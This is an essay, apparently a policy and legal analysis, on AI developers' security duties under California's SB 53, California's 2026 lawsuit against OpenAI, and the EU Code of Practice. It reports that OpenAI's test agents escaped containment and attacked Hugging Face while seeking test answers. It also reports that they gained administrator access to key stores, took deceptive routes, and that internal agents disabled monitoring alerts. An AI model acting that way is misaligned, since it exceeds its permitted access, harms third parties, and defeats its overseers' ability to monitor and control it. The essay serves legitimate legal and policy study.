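SB 53 protects certain employees who take information to the attorney general if they reasonably believe it shows a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An employee might report, for example, that the company's framework requires two people to approve each transfer of model weights but everyone on the team shares one password. If the company follows a weak framework, an employee can't rely on the first ground and would have to establish the second.

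Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed the law's special whistleblower protections to employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who notices a colleague copying model weights to a laptop probably doesn't qualify, though an engineer who guards the weights probably does. Lawmakers also removed protections for contractors, whom companies often hire to test their network security. Employees outside the protected group can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law.

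The protection is fairly strong for the employees it does cover. If an employee shows that reporting probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The employee can also ask a court for an immediate order and recover legal fees.

If a tip seems credible, the attorney general can issue an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony before any lawsuit. This is the best way to learn about a company's security, because a subpoena can cover access logs, network diagrams, the results of past break-in tests and engineers' complaints about any of these. But a company can resist or delay. In the suit over escaped agents, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little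 more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

A subpoena also can't produce a test report if nobody has tested whether a skilled team could reach the model weights. The attorney general would need someone to run the test, but SB 53 gives the state no right to send testers into a developer's network.

### The Midas Project's complaints against OpenAI

The Midas Project made the first prominent accusation under SB 53 in February 2026. OpenAI had just released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and rated the model's cybersecurity risk "high" under its Preparedness Framework. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI had promised that models with this rating would have special safeguards against deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities, and it appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated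 California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report it published with the model. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for such autonomy and relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

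A court would have to decide what OpenAI's sentence meant. The company's good faith would not settle the matter, because the good-faith exception does not cover a company's failure to follow its own framework. OpenAI could probably have avoided the dispute by amending the framework before the release and publishing its reasons. Johnston called the alleged violation embarrassing because SB 53 lets a company change its plan whenever it needs to.

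The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and it doesn't appear to have announced a case over that release since. In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year. OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework in May, promising to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini found no tiers in the reports for three later releases, one of them GPT-6 Astra.

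OpenAI said that it was confident it complied and that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It may have assigned the tiers privately. But the act requires a developer to publish a summary of its assessments under the framework, including the results, by the time it deploys the model, so assigning them privately might not satisfy the act.

The Midas Project made these accusations by comparing OpenAI's public documents with each other. Anyone who reads the report can see that a risk tier is missing. The same method would rarely work for the security of model weights, because nobody outside the company can see, for example, who opened the weight files.

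### Who would read the evidence

An attorney general who obtains those access logs needs staff who can interpret them. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reports that by November 2025 Bonta had announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". These staff were to help enforce all of California's AI laws, including those on chatbots, deepfakes and training data. Even with every post filled, the office might have only a few people for frontier developers, and an AI expert does not necessarily know how a foreign intelligence service breaks into a data centre.

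A more ambitious California bill, SB 69, would have required the attorney general to set up a dedicated AI team with legal and technical staff. The bill's author argued that state institutions "lack the capacity and expertise" to fully understand the technology, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. A committee held the bill back on 29 August 2025 (CalMatters, *SB 69*, 2025), a month before Newsom signed SB 53.

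The governor's budget for 2025–26 proposed $1.3 billion and 6,185 positions for the California Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs, according to the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2025). These totals are not very informative because they cover all the department's work, including legal services for state and local bodies and law enforcement.

The Office of Emergency Services was to have 1,914 positions in 2026–27. According to the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review, it also oversees the California Cybersecurity Integration Center and the State Threat Assessment System. These units probably know more about current attackers than the attorney general's lawyers do. But the Office of Emergency Services cannot sue a developer, so the two agencies would have to work together on any case about the security of model weights.

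*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own practices while empowering the government to verify their claims. This seems to overstate the government's power, since the act contains no audit or inspection power. The report concludes more cautiously that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

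The report's list of contributors also shows some of the competition for experts. One writer has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which is encouraging, but another now works at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

Governor Newsom has acknowledged some of these gaps. On 18 September 2026 he ordered state agencies to recommend, by 16 November, what to do about mandatory independent verification, auditors embedded in companies and wider incident reporting (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). If lawmakers required developers to report any theft of model weights, whether or not anyone was hurt, the state would at least learn of the thefts that developers discover.

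### A promise of "industry-standard" protection

Suppose a large developer's framework contains one sentence on security: "We protect unreleased model weights with industry-standard security measures." An employee tells the attorney general that the company does not do this, and the office obtains internal documents by subpoena.

The attorney general's lawyers first have to establish what the sentence means. The developer will say that "industry" means software companies in general, while the attorney general will want it to mean the few companies that train frontier models. The framework must also explain how the developer incorporates national and international standards, and any standard it names would help settle the question. If it names none, the office will need evidence of what competitors do, and competitors will have redacted much of that from their own frameworks. Once the meaning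 is settled, the outcome depends on what is in the documents.

| What the office finds | Could it prove a violation? |
|---|---|
| Former employees' accounts can still open the weight files | Probably. NIST's catalogue and ISO 27001 both deal with removing old access |
| The developer has no limit on outgoing data, though two of its four competitors do | Doubtful. Each side's expert could plausibly describe the industry differently |
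| A memo warns that a foreign intelligence service could copy the weights within a week | Probably not, if competitors are equally exposed |
| Executives called the security industry-standard after their own staff told them it was well below that | Very likely, as both a broken framework and a misleading statement |

The memo about the foreign intelligence service is the most alarming of these documents but among the least useful in court, because it is strong evidence that the security is inadequate and the developer never promised adequate security. The attorney general's office could argue that the framework is non-compliant because its one vague sentence hardly describes any "cybersecurity practices", and it might win. But the developer could then add two pages about passwords, staff training and locked doors. The longer framework would be harder to challenge, and the measures it describes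 would not keep the intelligence service out.

If the office proved three violations, the developer would owe at most $3 million. The developer could then replace "industry-standard" in its framework with "measures we consider appropriate" and publish a justification within 30 days. The next investigation would be harder, because the office would have to show that the developer did not consider its own measures appropriate. If the original framework had promised SL3 security, the office could have asked a specialist whether ten experienced attackers with $1 million would get in. But SB 53 gives developers little reason to make testable promises.

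## California's lawsuit against OpenAI over its escaped test agents

Bonta's first large case over a frontier developer's security relies on laws much older and broader than SB 53. On 16 November 2026 he sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over a July cyberattack that the company's AI agents carried out during testing. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) relays a BBC report that this appears to be the first lawsuit by a US state over the attack. If the case goes to trial, the court will have to decide whether OpenAI's security was adequate, but neither law defines adequate security.

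### From the attack to the complaint

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing experimental models' hacking abilities in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. About 700 agents running on those models escaped and attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days, according to the complaint. Hugging Face's investigation indicated that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)).

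Other states reacted before California did. On 3 August, 15 states led by Iowa wrote to OpenAI to demand transparency, arguing that the experimental model had run without adequate safeguards or oversight, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama, one of the 15, announced a subpoena on 24 August. In *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the Alabama Attorney General accused the company of a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards", although the investigation had only just begun.

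Bonta announced a formal investigation in early September and served a subpoena on 30 September. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) made the subpoena public the next day. Bonta sued OpenAI less than seven weeks later.

Eight other states had filed coordinated suits against OpenAI in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares them with earlier claims against Meta. Those suits concern what ChatGPT says to children and vulnerable adults, not whether OpenAI can contain the models it is testing.

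### Two old laws instead of SB 53

The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and the section of the state's Civil Code on ending public nuisances. Neither the caption nor the complaint's opening paragraphs cite SB 53.

SB 53's incident reporting rules did not help Bonta, because they require a developer to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody reported an injury from the Hugging Face attack. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

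Some of the allegations would still fit SB 53. The complaint accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous, robust monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework called for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). A large developer that breaks its own frontier AI framework violates SB 53. But OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May, so the two sides might first have to argue about which document counts as its framework under the law. SB 53 also provides only for penalties, while Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

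The Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and the state needs to prove only one of the three.

- **Fraudulent** is probably the easiest to prove. The state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive members of the public. It does not have to show that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone lost money.
- **Unlawful** requires the state to show that OpenAI broke some other law, which could be SB 53.
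- **Unfair** is the least settled. Some California courts weigh the harm a practice does against its usefulness, much as Hand did with the barge. Others ask whether the practice violates a policy that the legislature has already declared.

To establish a public nuisance, the state has to show that OpenAI created a condition that substantially and unreasonably interferes with a public right and affects a considerable number of people. In 2017, a California appeals court held three companies liable for a public nuisance because they or their predecessors had promoted lead paint for use inside homes despite knowing the danger. That decision helps explain why Bonta stresses in his complaint that OpenAI acted "knowingly".

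The comparison with lead paint also exposes a weakness in the state's case, because the paint was still on people's walls when the court ruled, whereas the attack on Hugging Face ended in July. The state therefore has to persuade the court that the nuisance is OpenAI's continuing practice of testing dangerous models without adequate controls. Bonta argues that this practice could put critical infrastructure and institutions at risk (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI can reply that it has since changed the practice, and that a risk to the public is not yet an interference with the public's rights.

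OpenAI could also argue that the legislature chose narrow duties for frontier AI developers when it passed SB 53 in 2025, and that a court should not widen them through a general law. California's Supreme Court held in *Cel-Tech* (1999) that plaintiffs cannot use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct that a more specific law clearly permits. But SB 53 doesn't permit anyone to let agents attack another company. It only leaves some incidents off the list that developers must report, and under its terms, its duties add to those in other laws. The argument seems weak against the lawsuit as a whole, though it might work against a claim that OpenAI should have reported more incidents.

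### What the state could win

Bonta wants an injunction to stop the alleged violations and an order to abate the nuisance. He also wants OpenAI to return any money it obtained improperly, give up the profits from the alleged violations, and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The penalties apply separately to the two defendants, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC, so they could together owe up to $5,000 per violation. The total depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations.

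| What counts as one violation | Number | Highest total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control that OpenAI allegedly admitted | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each hostile action in the attack, as Headwaters Wire reports the figure | 17,600 | $88 million |
| Each customer whom OpenAI misled | 1 million (invented) | $5 billion |

California courts have accepted very large numbers of violations in deception cases. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson after the trial judge had counted each misleading marketing message as a separate violation. The state therefore has a financial reason to focus on what OpenAI told the public, even if the security failure matters more. A $400,000 penalty would make no difference to a company of OpenAI's size, but a court order to stop certain tests might.

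### Arguing inadequacy without a technical standard

California argues in the opening paragraphs of its complaint that the attack was foreseeable, and that OpenAI broke its own policies and public assurances and overlooked warnings. Those paragraphs do not mention a list of controls or a security level, or compare OpenAI with its competitors.

The California Attorney General's argument about foreseeability begins with the claim that OpenAI knew its models could find new vulnerabilities in computer networks and carry out attacks by themselves, and that they sometimes took destructive or deceptive routes to finish a task. While training and testing these models, OpenAI nevertheless left out or removed the safeguards it uses in public versions. There can be a good reason to do that, since testers can't find out how well a model hacks if it refuses to try. But a developer that removes the safeguards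 inside the model has to rely more on the barriers around it.

OpenAI has said that its agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers, so it could argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack. The state's best reply is that the models were dangerous partly because they could find unknown vulnerabilities, so OpenAI could have foreseen that they might find one, even if it couldn't have known which. The state will still have to show that OpenAI knew, or should have known, that the test environment was weak. Proving that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous is easier, because the company has published warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks for years.

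Bonta also uses material OpenAI published after the attack. Boone reports that the complaint cites the company's October disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, as well as OpenAI research that found more capable models are harder to supervise. These publications are better evidence of whether the danger continues than of what OpenAI knew in July. If such research helps the state win, other developers' lawyers may advise them to publish less of it, which would leave future judges with less evidence.

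The argument about policies and assurances resembles the FTC's case against Wyndham. The California Attorney General says OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes (closed environments) strong enough to prevent a breakout. If OpenAI gave those assurances and did neither, the court can find its statements misleading without deciding how much security is enough. OpenAI will probably answer that "robust" is too vague to be true or false. That answer is more convincing for monitoring than for containment, because 700 agents broke out.

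The state also says that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. Whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them will matter in court. If engineers saw them and continued testing, OpenAI is in much the same position as Wyndham after its second breach, when it could hardly claim to be surprised by a third. If nobody noticed them, the state has to show that a reasonable developer would have. OpenAI's own account helps the state here, because the company says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

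*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other incidents in the complaint, involving the software repository RubyGems, the German site DseWiki, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. The state says agents also gained administrator access to important OpenAI systems, including the one that stores the company's passwords and keys. OpenAI or outsiders identified many of these incidents only after July. The incidents are good evidence that the problem was widespread, but an incident is evidence that OpenAI ignored a warning only if someone there could have known about it at the time.

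No court has tested these claims, but OpenAI has acknowledged a good deal of what happened. Much of the dispute is about whether the company was at fault.

| Subject | What OpenAI has acknowledged | What California alleges |
|---|---|---|
| The escape | Experimental models got past controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its research systems and Hugging Face's | The attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment |
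| Detection | It learned of the attack from Hugging Face | It had ignored or missed signs for weeks |
| Other incidents | It has publicly disclosed 27 | It told investigators of more than 80 and refused to give details of them all |
| Public statements | It says it has been open about the problem since July | Its assurances about monitoring and containment misled customers and the public |

### The dispute over information

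Bonta says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents 80 or more times during testing, and he has publicized this number more than any other. If it is right, at least 53 of these incidents were not public when he sued. The complaint's opening paragraphs do not define a loss of control, so the term could cover both a two-day attack on another company and an agent opening one prohibited website. Until someone publishes a breakdown, the total shows that OpenAI's controls failed often, but not how serious the failures were.

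OpenAI had no general duty under SB 53 to report the less serious of these incidents, so the state had to use subpoenas. The California Attorney General says the company responded with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described some of the incidents in general terms, but refused to provide detailed information on every incident it knew of. The complaint concludes that OpenAI "failed to substantially comply" with the September subpoena, according to Headwaters Wire.

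This account comes from one side and covers less than seven weeks of correspondence. Collecting the records of more than 80 incidents takes time, and a company might reasonably hesitate to hand over details of weaknesses it has not yet fixed. But messages OpenAI had already sent to outsiders should have been among the easiest records to produce, and it is harder to see why the state's copies of those needed redactions.

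Bonta could have asked a court to enforce the subpoena before he sued, but the lawsuit gives him broader tools. Each side can now demand the other's documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can punish a party that refuses. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) opens with the accusation that OpenAI obstructed the state's investigations. Getting the records may have been one of Bonta's reasons for suing so quickly. If so, he filed the case before he knew everything that might support it. The complaint says that the full extent of the violations is unknown.

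Bonta's office will need more than the records. The records of a single attack by 700 agents could run to millions of lines, and OpenAI's engineers will know much better than anyone in his office which lines matter.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit seemed to target OpenAI alone for a problem that all the major AI labs have found. He told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI would keep engaging constructively with the attorney general.

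The point about other labs appeals to industry custom, and some evidence supports it. Johnson reports that evaluators, including METR, have testified to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. But Hand rejected the same kind of defence in the tugboat case. The argument is more persuasive as a complaint about fairness, because a state that believes the problem is industry-wide could have written rules for the whole industry.

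OpenAI announced many of its improvements in August. Lecher (2026), in *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, quotes its promises of more isolated sandboxes, less internet access, tighter control over access to model weights, and more computing power for monitoring models' written reasoning. California's rules of evidence generally prevent the state from using these later measures to prove that OpenAI was at fault in July, so that companies are not afraid to make repairs. The measures are more useful to the state as a basis for the court order it wants, since OpenAI can hardly call them impractical.

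Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, saying that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags" (The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)). A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond, so OpenAI's first formal response was not due before mid-December. OpenAI may first argue that the complaint fails even if every fact alleged is true. A ruling on that argument would be the first sign of whether these old laws can apply to a developer's internal tests.

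A non-profit law firm has also sued OpenAI in a California state court over the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Private plaintiffs who sue under the Unfair Competition Law must show that they lost money or property themselves. Bonta doesn't have to, so his case is more likely to reach the question of whether the security was adequate.

### The 2025 restructuring agreement

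California also has some influence over OpenAI that most states lack. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and state attorneys general supervise how charities use their assets. To restructure its business in 2025, OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated.

Bonta cleared the plan after OpenAI signed a binding agreement with his office. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Politico reporting cited in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation and can stop the company from releasing a model.

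A specific promise to the state can be easier to enforce than a general duty to the public. If OpenAI had agreed that the committee would review every model and the committee failed to review one, Bonta could prove the breach from the committee's minutes. The minutes might also help in this lawsuit, because they could show what senior people knew about the test environment before July.

But the agreement lets a committee inside OpenAI judge what is secure. If the committee had reviewed the test environment and wrongly approved it, it might still have done everything the agreement required. Its power to stop releases also couldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened before OpenAI had released the models. The complaint's caption lists no claim for breach of the agreement. Bonta may be saving that claim, or he may think the agreement doesn't cover what went wrong.

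Few states could copy this arrangement. Google and Meta have always been for-profit companies, so no attorney general can demand security commitments from them as a condition of approving a charity's restructuring.

### What the case could settle about agents and model weights

A judgment against OpenAI would establish that a developer can break California law through tests it runs on its own machines, before it sells anything. It might also settle whether a developer may rely on AI monitors to contain agents that are good at hacking, and how soon a company should notice that its agents have escaped. Other developers would have to respond even if the court never specified a required level of security.

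A settlement is at least as likely, and it would resolve fewer legal questions. OpenAI could agree to the measures it has already announced and pay a penalty without admitting fault. To get an enforceable order, the state will have to avoid the vague wording that led a court to vacate the FTC's order in *LabMD*. An order to test hacking agents only on machines with no route to the internet would be clear enough.

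The case has some bearing on the security of model weights, because the measures that stop an agent from getting out, such as limits on outgoing data and close control of passwords, also make the weights harder to steal. The allegation that comes closest to showing the weights were at risk is that agents gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's passwords and keys. If that is true, a skilled human intruder who had got as far into the network might have done the same.

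But a finding that OpenAI failed to contain its agents would not establish how capable a thief a developer must be able to stop. OpenAI chose which models to test and could measure their abilities beforehand, but no company can measure a foreign intelligence service's abilities that way. The state can also point to a successful attack that the victim noticed, whereas a theft of weights may go unnoticed.

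The nuisance claim could matter most for model weights. If the court accepts that dangerous tests are a public nuisance because they might harm hospitals or power grids, an attorney general could argue the same about badly protected weights before anyone steals them. The state would have to prove how likely a theft is and how much harm it would do, without an attack like the one on Hugging Face as evidence.

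## How the EU Code of Practice gives content to "adequate" cybersecurity

The EU's AI Act defines adequate security no better than the laws behind California's lawsuit do. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which most of the leading developers have signed, fills part of the gap. It sets out ten safety and security commitments for providers of the most capable models, the sixth of which covers cybersecurity.

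A signatory to the Code promises to protect its models and their physical infrastructure well enough that the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release are "acceptable". That word is vague, as "adequate" is, but each company must write down and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk, usually as a series of thresholds for what a model can do. It must also add a safety margin in case its protections fail, and hold back any model that doesn't meet the criteria.

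### The attackers a Security Goal must cover

In its Security Goal, a signatory states which attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and "other expected threat actors".

In the Code's glossary, the non-state attackers are roughly as capable as ten experienced cybersecurity professionals and spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company. Apart from the currency, they closely match the attacker in RAND's SL3. Insider threats include executives, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, AI models that copy out their own weights, and accidental leaks.

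An official could therefore quote the glossary to reject a security goal that covers only amateur attackers. None of the American state laws gives an attorney general anything as specific.

The Code does not list foreign intelligence services, so a company must include them only if they are "expected". In deciding this, the company has to consider its models' current and expected capabilities, presumably because more capable models attract more capable thieves. But the Code does not specify whether "expected" refers to what the company actually expects or what a well-informed outsider would expect. The second reading makes more sense, since under the first a company could reduce its duties by not finding out who wants its weights.

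The Code also doesn't specify how reliably the security must work. A signatory must "meet" its Security Goal, but the Code sets no required probability of success, so a company that expects to stop nine in ten attacks and one that expects to stop six in ten could both claim to comply.

The Code is clearer than SB 53 about how long a developer must protect a model. Signatories must protect it until they publish its weights for download or securely delete them, so a company can't argue that a model counts as "released" once customers can use it online.

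A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This is sensible, because a thief has little reason to steal a model when a better one is free. But a company's model might be worse than a free one at most tasks and better at finding software vulnerabilities, and the Code does not explain how to compare the two. Signatories agree to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks. That suggests comparing the models' dangerous abilities rather than their average performance.

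### Controls, substitutes and outside reviews

A signatory must put in place "appropriate" protections to meet its Security Goal, including those in an appendix to the Code. The appendix pairs each protection with an objective.

| Area | Examples of listed controls |
|---|---|
| General security | Multi-factor authentication, email filtering, rules on removable media, regular software updates |
| Stored and running weights | A register of every device that holds weights, alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device, encryption, restricted access to data centres |
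| Software and people with access to weights | Explicit permission for each, rechecked at least every six months; limits on how much data an interface can send out |
| Insiders | Background checks, staff training, closed environments around models, checks for tampering with training data |
| Assurance | Attempted break-ins by a test team, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, integrity tests for staff, a team that responds to alerts |

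A company may leave out a listed control if it achieves the same objective another way. For example, the Code lists a policy on removable media, which should reduce the risk from infected or misused portable devices. A company could instead use computers without ports for such devices. It must justify the substitute in its Model Report, which it gives the AI Office for each model. This is better than a pure checklist because the company and the AI Office can discuss whether a measure works rather than whether it is on the list.

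The list is also only a minimum, so a company with every listed control may still not meet its goal. Some of the more demanding items apply only "as appropriate". One is confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect weights while a chip is processing them, when ordinary encryption can't.

The security commitment covers a model's whole life, including training, but a company may add protections in stages as the model becomes more capable. It cannot delay them just because a secure data centre is behind schedule. If the model becomes dangerously capable in March and the stronger protections arrive in September, the company falls short of the Code for six months. But it may not have to tell the AI Office much about that gap at the time, because the Model Report is normally due only when the model goes on the market.

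The Code's security provisions are weakest on outside reviews. A signatory needs them only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the Code does not specify who decides that. A signatory with a large security department could probably avoid them for years. The rules for testing what a model can do are stricter. A signatory must use independent evaluators unless the model is similar to or safer than one already judged safe, or the signatory has searched and found nobody qualified.

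An industry paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, had asked for outside model testing to be optional, and for the Code to encourage it where a company lacked its own experts. It argued that few qualified assessors existed. The final Code mostly rejected this approach for model testing but adopted a similar one for security, where outside experts are arguably much more plentiful. A company that commissions an outside security review must attach the report to its Model Report, as far as confidentiality allows.

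### What happened to RAND's SL3

Earlier versions referred to RAND's scale by name. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published on 19 December 2024, used SL3 as its benchmark. It called this level appropriate and said feedback on it was expected. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) kept SL3 as the minimum.

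| | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Security against non-state attackers and insiders, in line with SL3 | "At least" SL3 or equivalent | Security against ten professionals with €1 million, and against insiders |
| State attackers | Companies that expect them "are encouraged" to aim for SL4 or above | Higher goals such as SL4 or SL5, as the detailed measures specify | Companies must include them if they are "expected" |
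| What to protect | Weights and related secrets, such as unpublished algorithmic insights | Weights and related secrets, including training data and code | Models and their physical infrastructure |

The final text mentions RAND's report only as an example of guidance with which a company can compare its security, but the glossary still contains the description of the minimum attacker. The final text is arguably stricter than the second draft on state attackers, because it commits companies to what the draft only encouraged.

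The final Code dropped the upper steps of the scale. Under the third draft, an official could have asked whether a company should be at SL3, SL4 or SL5, and each level specified a rough number of attackers and their budget. Under the final text, the official asks whether the company expects a state to attack. If so, the Code does not specify how large an operation to plan for, although the attacker's budget at SL5 is a hundred times that at SL4.

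The narrower list of what to protect is also a loss. Someone who steals a company's training methods may be able to build a comparable model, given enough computing power. General network security will give these secrets some protection, but the specific controls in the appendix concern the weights. Recital 115 of the AI Act mentions protecting algorithms and data sets, so the AI Office could still raise the subject under the act itself.

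The third draft also required "state-of-the-art" protections, but the final text requires "appropriate" ones. Under the glossary, companies can meet this standard by following best practice, defined as what providers of these models accept as working best. That brings back industry custom, the benchmark that Judge Hand refused to treat as final in the tugboat case. Samwald and colleagues partly offset this by adding that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art.

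The drafters may have removed the RAND label because they did not want a European code to depend on a scale that an American research organization can revise. They had also said they wanted to avoid unnecessary "proxy terms or metrics". But the label had been useful to people outside the companies. An early version of METR's example framework for developers included a promise of at least SL3 security. The summary of METR's (2025) version for the final Code instead mentions encrypting weights, limiting unmonitored internal access and guarding against insiders, and readers can't tell from that list whom the measures should stop.

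### Two companies with different goals

Suppose two signatories sell equally capable models. Company A's Security Goal covers organized criminals and insiders, while Company B's also covers foreign intelligence services.

The AI Office can start with Company A's definitions. If Company A defines "organized criminals" as less capable than the ten professionals described in the Code's glossary, or leaves AI models out of "insiders", its security goal falls short of the Code's minimum, and it has little basis for disputing that.

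If the definitions are sound, the AI Office has to argue that Company A should have expected a state to attack. It would look for evidence such as warnings from security agencies, past break-in attempts, or a speech in which Company A's chief executive called for export controls because foreign governments want to steal AI models. Company A could answer that nobody has shown that a state is interested in its models in particular, and that its goal already covers much of what a foreign service would do, since an engineer bribed by a foreign service still counts as an insider. The dispute would then narrow to attacks such as tampering with hardware before delivery or using several unknown software flaws at once.

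The AI Office can also ask why the remaining risk is acceptable. If Company A's own tests show that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company has to explain why it accepts the risk of theft by a state, which it has no plan to prevent. This may be the stronger objection, because the Code requires the company to justify accepting the risk, and the AI Office only has to find the flaw in that justification.

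Company B has named the right attackers, so the AI Office would next ask whether its protections can stop them. Suppose Company B has every listed control, and ten experts it hired spent three months trying to reach the weights and failed. That is weak evidence for Company B, which promised to stop organizations with a hundred people or more, although it would be fairly good evidence for Company A.

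| Possible objection | Ground | Against Company A | Against Company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal leaves out an expected attacker | Measure 6.1 | Strong if there is evidence that states are interested | None |
| The protections don't meet the goal | Measure 6.2 | Weak if a ten-person test team failed | Strong unless Company B has better evidence |
| The remaining risk of theft is not acceptable | Commitments 4 and 6 | Strong if the model is dangerous | Depends on how good the protections are |
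| The security is inadequate even though the company followed the Code | Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act | Possible, but a last resort | Possible, but probably unnecessary |

Company B could therefore be in more trouble than Company A even if its security is better. It might want to delete intelligence services from its goal, but this would be harder than it is for a developer in California to weaken its framework. Company B would have to explain the change to the AI Office, and its old goal would be written proof that it expected states to attack.

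### What signing changes

The AI Act requires companies to have adequate security whether or not they sign the Code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that they could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

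The Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so a company that signs can still be found non-compliant. The Commission has approved the Code's method but not what each company writes when using it, so a signatory's Security Goal can still be too weak.

The Commission lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). It has the same commitments on protecting model weights as the full signatories, but must show in other ways that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright duties.

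Meta refused to sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). Meta still has to provide adequate security, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies outside the Code must demonstrate compliance by other means. Meta could submit its own account of the attackers it expects, the protections it uses and the results of its tests, without calling any of this a Security Goal. It could also argue that the act requires less than the Code does.

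That argument would be hard to win for security. The AI Office has one detailed, officially endorsed description of adequate protection and would probably compare Meta's measures with it. If Meta planned only for attackers weaker than the ten professionals described in the Code, it would have to explain why a lower level of security is adequate for Meta than for Google. Meta therefore probably has more freedom to choose the form of its evidence than the level of its security.

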